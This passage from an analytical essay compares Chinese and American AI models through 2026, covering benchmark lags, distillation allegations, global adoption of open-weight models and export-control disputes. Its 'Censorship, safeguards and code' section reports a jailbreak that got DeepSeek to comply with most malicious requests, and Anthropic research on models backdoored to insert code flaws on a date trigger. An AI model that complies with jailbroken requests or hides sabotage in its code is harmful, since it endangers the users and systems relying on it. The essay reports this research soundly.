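Altman and Amodei deserve even less credit than that, because neither had made a forecast that R1 could confirm. Altman had said that the lead was "far from guaranteed", and Amodei had not mentioned a Chinese model at all. Eric Schmidt took a risk by saying on 15 December that China had caught up. He was wrong about the models available at the time, but R1 came close to making him right five weeks later.

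### The lag since R1

The best test of the claims is whether Chinese developers stayed close. Epoch's scores show how the gap moved during 2025.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.3) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.3) | 3.0 |
| 31 May 2025 | o3 (146.8) | DeepSeek-R1, May version (141.8) | 5.0 |
| 31 July 2025 | Grok 4 (147.4) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3) | 2.2 |
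| 31 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 8.7 |

Chinese developers narrowed the gap that January and came closest in the summer, but by December they were much further behind. Their best score then was one that American models had passed in April. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, and notes that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

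CAISI's tests had similar results. In its September 2025 comparison, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models. It also found that more Chinese companies were reaching the front of the domestic field. China's lag therefore depends less on how well any one company does.

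CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was as good as American models only two months old. The estimates differ mainly because they were based on different tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
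| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the first three tests, which are public and on which the best models already score close to the maximum. It did far worse on the last three, which DeepSeek's report had left out. Developers cannot see the questions in PortBench, and only a few outsiders may have seen those in the ARC set, so the answers are unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

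CAISI combines the tests into one measure of ability, much as Epoch does. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, this means that if GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving a task, V4 has about a 7% chance.

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to hear that America is winning. When it published the 2025 results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points out that CAISI's results show a widening gap, while the index from the private testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Its finding that V4 is months behind looks sound, though the claim that the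 gap is growing is less certain.

### Kimi K3

The headlines reversed two and a half months after the V4 report, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40% less. Until then, American leaders and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by 6 to 12 months.

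K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places it just behind the two leading American models on many benchmarks. Its success was broad, but "erased" was too strong, since even the favourable comparisons left K3 behind the leaders on most work other than web design.

K3 was further behind on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in CAISI's preliminary results, K3 was well behind the American leaders at turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI based its estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so few that a model solving half of them could easily have a true success rate between 35 and 65%. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested a wider set of models, put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The British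 tests therefore suggest that the lag on cyber tasks was shrinking at about the time CAISI saw the general gap widen.

### Why the measures disagree

Stanford University has gone further than any of these testers and called the gap effectively closed. Its 2025 comparison relied partly on Arena votes, which measure what people like. Those votes are useful for predicting which product consumers will choose, but the kind of test that CAISI and the British institute run is much more relevant to Altman's warning about cyberweapons.

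The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends almost as much on the date of the measurement as on the test. Suppose that Chinese developers release a good new model every four months, and that each one matches the best American model from six months earlier. The best Chinese model is then six months behind on the day of its release and ten months behind just before the next one, although nobody has slowed down. A journalist who writes on release day and an analyst who writes three months later will report different gaps, and both may be right.

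The testers also compare different things. The British figure covers open-weight models from any country, though the strongest have recently been Chinese. CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier. An index that weights mathematics and hacking equally will also show a different lag from one that is mostly mathematics.

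The more careful tests put the lag at about four to eight months for most of the period since R1. That was a good reason to stop believing in a comfortable lead of two or three years. The tests give little evidence that China was steadily catching up, because the lag on Epoch's index had already fallen to about four months by the end of 2024.

### How distillation changes the reading

Chinese models may have come close to American ones partly by training on their outputs. In the week of the market crash, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but they deny including such answers on purpose. In his essay, Amodei took no position on the allegation and accepted DeepSeek's account for the sake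 of argument.

Distillation cannot easily explain R1's main achievement. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and R1-Zero's training method needs only problems and their correct answers. Outside researchers could also try the published method. Training on another model's answers may still have made V3 a better base for R1.

In DeepSeek's experiments, a smaller model did better when it was trained on examples from a stronger model, a method called distillation, than when it learned by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's engineers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters directly by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. When they instead trained a Qwen model of the same size on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1, it scored 72.6%, at a lower cost.

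The allegations grew more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. In September US agencies also warned about the distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and neither its count of exchanges nor the agencies' warning shows how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

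The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. That is plausible because a model learns from another's outputs only what those outputs contain, and American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks. Distillation would also help explain why Chinese models do so much better on familiar tests than on hidden ones, but training hard for public benchmarks would produce the same gap without distillation.

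If distillation matters a great deal, the claim that Chinese models are close to American ones still holds, because it concerns what the models can do, not how they learned to do it. The claim that China will overtake the United States is weakened more. A developer that learns from American models has to wait for them to appear, so it can follow closely but can't use distillation to get ahead. Altman's worry about theft would also look more justified, and Chinese test scores would be weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories could do alone.

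By November 2026, better defences against distillation and new limits on rented chips had begun to test whether Chinese developers had depended on American models and chips. If the lag grew after those changes, as estimates reported that month suggested it could, that would be evidence that they had. It would not show which had mattered more, because the US tightened access to both at nearly the same time.

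## The worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers have won users around the world without overtaking the American leaders, by offering reliable models at low prices. Most people who use AI at work don't need the best model. A shop that wants its product descriptions in five languages, for example, can usually use one that is a few months behind the frontier. Altman and Amodei warned in 2024 about who would lead in AI, and it isn't obvious that they feared this kind of success.

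### Why users choose a model that trails

An example with invented numbers shows how a weaker model can cost less overall. A company receives 100,000 customer questions a month, and its staff handle the ones its model gets wrong, at $1 each. The stronger model costs 10 cents a question and gets 95% right, so the company pays $10,000 for the model and $5,000 for staff. The weaker model costs 1 cent a question and gets 90% right, so the company pays $1,000 for the model and $10,000 for staff, which is $4,000 less in total. If each mistake cost $5, as it might in legal work, the stronger model would be cheaper by $16,000.

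Open weights also let customers choose who runs the model. Hosting companies compete to offer the same DeepSeek model, which keeps the price down. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone else. Customers can also train the model further on their own documents. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up seven gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

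American suppliers and officials also cannot switch off a Chinese model that someone has downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Anyone who had downloaded a Chinese model could have kept using it during the suspension. President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them.

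### Popularity and military power

In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has. He said this danger does not depend on whether a model's weights are open or whether American businesses use it. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

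He is right that the two are different. A downloaded model sends its developer no data and usually earns it no money, so its popularity abroad doesn't give the Chinese army better weapons. But popularity can bring commercial and political influence. Developers who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services, and people who ask a Chinese chatbot about Taiwan may get the Chinese government's position.

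### How far the models have spread

Developers share most open-weight models on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Chinese models were also the starting point for 70% of the new adapted versions that developers uploaded in February 2026.

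Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated test that downloads a tiny model every hour adds far more to the count than a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. China's lead in downloads therefore comes largely from models too small to be frontier models.

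*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter count, with at most one download of a model per user per day, and included image and speech models. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations received 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%. More than half of downloads went to models uploaded by unaffiliated individuals and online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' work. China's lead was much narrower than on the looser count, but these data end just as China was overtaking the United States on that count.

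OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, measures use more directly because it counts tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) found that Chinese open models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, while open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%. Closed models accounted for about 70%. By mid-2026 the Chinese share was about 61%, according to the National Law Review article, though that figure may include closed Chinese models.

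| Chinese share of | Around the end of 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads of the tracked language models | 29% (to March 2025) | 56% (to March 2026) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, open models only | 2.8% (November 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, all models | 1.2% in the lowest week | Nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025 |

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its customers are a limited group and its figures overrepresent models that people can't easily buy elsewhere. A large company that uses Claude or GPT probably buys it directly and so isn't counted. OpenRouter's customers also switch models quickly. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1% the following January, when a month-old model from the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

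Scientists have adopted Chinese models too, but mostly in China. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 whose authors had used language models in their research since 2023. Of the papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, 44.2% used GPT and 22.0% used Qwen. Dunivin adjusted for other differences between the papers and estimated that 37.1% of those with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used an open model from outside China.

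Ordinary people are more likely to use DeepSeek as a free chatbot. Microsoft estimated its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and at 11 to 14% in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda (full list in Republic World, 2026). Its use stayed low in North America and Europe. American services face restrictions in several of the countries where DeepSeek's share was highest, and ClickOrlando (2026) reports that DeepSeek is often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

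These figures are shares of a market that is small in some of the countries. They come from Microsoft, which sells competing products. According to its *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the company estimates AI use from data on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. The figure for China looks too high, because the data firm QuestMobile found that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, had overtaken DeepSeek in monthly users there by August 2025.

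Some American products run on Chinese models, though their customers may not know it. The popular programming tool Cursor built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer, according to The Decoder. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap.

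### What was visible at the end of 2024

Very little of this had happened when Altman and Amodei published their warnings. Meta's Llama was the usual choice for adapting an open model, and in August 2024 it was the basis for 44% of new adapted versions. Qwen appeared to lead in June because of a spike that Lambert and Brand attribute mostly to spam. Qwen's real rise began with Qwen2.5 in September.

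Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in quality before users moved to them. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Someone who followed open models closely could have predicted by New Year that users would move to Chinese models, but in July 2024 the evidence suggested they would choose Meta's.

### Who foresaw it

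Altman treated adoption abroad as part of the contest. In his July 2024 article, he wrote that making open-source models readily available to developers in the coalition's countries would strengthen its advantage. He also wrote that leadership meant exporting values as well as technology. But he gave the point little space and did not consider that the popular open models might be Chinese. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so in practice he was recommending other companies' models.

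Two days earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, to accompany Llama 3.1. Like Altman, he was concerned about rivalry with China and the theft of American models, but he concluded that the models should be open. He argued that closing them would not keep them from China, because the weights fit on a thumb drive, China is good at espionage, and most technology companies could not prevent the theft. If the models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups and universities would not. He thought that America's advantage lay in open, decentralised innovation, and that giving it up would make the United States less likely to lead at all.

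Zuckerberg also told Bloomberg that it was unrealistic to expect the United States to be years ahead of China, but that even a lead of a few months could compound over time. His forecast was more accurate than Schmidt's, which put the US lead at two or three years. Zuckerberg's policy suited Meta's business, as Altman's suited OpenAI's. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as he had depended on Apple's phones.

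The strongest objection to his policy was that Chinese developers and the Chinese army could use Llama too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta replied that the researchers had no permission and that the model was out of date. Their use of the model without permission shows that a licence can do little to prevent misuse once the weights are public.

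Zuckerberg correctly predicted that developers would build on free models, but he wrongly expected them to choose Meta's. Llama 4 disappointed its users in 2025, and Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January to zero by August. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April 2026, as available only through an API.

Other people came closer. In May 2024 Josep Bori, an analyst at GlobalData, questioned a plan to restrict exports of closed models when the industry was moving towards open ones (Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?*). In December 2024 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, predicted that China would begin to lead in AI because it led in open models, and worried that Chinese models would spread Chinese censorship. His company benefits from interest in open models, and China has not taken the overall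 lead, but he identified how Chinese AI would gain influence. His prediction came too late to inform either Altman's article or Amodei's essay.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

Altman changed his position on open models after DeepSeek-R1. In the Reddit session where he said OpenAI's lead would shrink, he also wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about them. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which Altman presented as an American foundation for AI, based on democratic values. He told CNBC that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this prospect "loomed large" in the decision to release them.

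The Trump administration had made a similar argument two weeks earlier in its AI Action Plan, which turned Zuckerberg's view into official policy a year to the day after his letter. The plan described open models as having geostrategic value because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards.

The release is some evidence that Altman took the adoption of Chinese models seriously, but OpenAI gave up little by making it. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, which customers could not download and which scores about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index. Alibaba's best open model was already about five points ahead of gpt-oss-120b.

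Even so, developers adopted OpenAI's models quickly. In Lambert and Brand's comparison, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads after 180 days as the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. Few popular models are that size, which makes a high ratio easier to reach, but gpt-oss-120b also had six times the downloads of the second most popular. One likely reason for its popularity is that it runs on a single good chip. Many developers used this American model even though it scored lower than a free Chinese rival, which suggests that they had chosen Chinese models for convenience and price, and would switch for the same reasons.

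### Censorship, safeguards and code

Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI models, put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to R1, which refused about 85% of them. Open weights make this easier to correct. Within a month the American search company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics and published the retrained model. But most users don't modify the models they use, and slanted answers are harder for them to notice than refusals.

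CAISI found a larger difference in safeguards. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the American models CAISI evaluated, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so openness alone doesn't explain the difference. But anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, so even good safeguards on an open model deter little beyond casual misuse.

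In tests published in November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained nothing political, and 27% of the time when the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught the model to do this. The increase may have been an unintended side effect of training R1 to avoid certain subjects.

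A developer could in principle build a deliberate trap into a model. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported training models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. No one has publicly shown such a trap in a major Chinese model, but ordinary testing might not find one. A company can limit the damage by checking the code before running it, as it should with code from any model.

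### Dependence on Beijing

China can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so it can't cut off users overnight. It could stop supplying new versions, and the old ones would slowly fall behind. In October 2026 the Chinese government took a step towards giving itself the power to stop the supply of new versions.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold. The draft would exempt open-source work already in the public domain, and exporters of other open-source AI could get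 simplified or automatic licences. The controls would also not cover access through websites and APIs, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft may change after public consultation, but exporters had to begin registering covered technologies at once. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the supply, not that it is about to. By the end of 2026 a company in Brazil or India had reason to worry about both governments, because the American government had already cut foreigners off from a model and the Chinese government had proposed rules that would let it do the same.

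### What users gain

Most of the benefits of open models don't depend on where the developer is based. A researcher can store the exact model used in an experiment so that others can repeat the work years later, which they can't do with a closed model once the company has withdrawn it. Dunivin cautions that open weights are not the same as open science, since developers often keep their training data secret. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, lists analysing sensitive data and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models, and warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

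Amodei, whose company competes with these models, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He has reservations about models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. Supporters of openness answer that defenders get the same tools. Amodei thinks biology may favour the attacker, since a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. That argument applies equally to American open models.

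### The dispute of 2026

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes options that officials had studied since 2025, including sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and liability for American companies that host the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to make regulated companies "back off".

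More than 50 technology companies backed an open letter in support of open weights (eWeek, *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised the letter, and Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so supporting open weights also suited its business. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested that America's closest allies consider banning Chinese models that put privacy or security at risk. Signing the letter did not strictly contradict that suggestion, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed a good deal.

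Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei had rejected a ban. He asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Such tests would address misuse more directly than a rule based on nationality, but a U.S. testing requirement can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights outside the United States.

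The warnings of 2024 only partly fit these events. Altman had written that authoritarian rulers would keep AI's scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. Two years later, Chinese companies were giving models away, while the American government had cut foreigners off from the best ones. This doesn't refute him, because he was describing what such rulers would do if they led, and a company that trails has more reason to give its models away. Beijing's October proposal, made when Chinese developers were close to the frontier, is the first real sign that he may have been right.

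The spread of Chinese models provides almost no evidence about Amodei's main fear, as he pointed out himself, but it gives other countries less reason to accept the terms of his entente. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed global adoption of American AI among three difficult questions facing the US government.

The remedies that Altman and Amodei stressed in 2024 are poorly suited to countering the worldwide use of Chinese open-weight models. Chip controls may delay the next Chinese flagship, but the popular small models need far less computing power. Qwen3-0.6B, which users have downloaded 108 million times, took roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. Protecting data centres from theft doesn't make an American model any cheaper for a developer in Addis Ababa. OpenAI released an open model and won users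 among people who wanted one.
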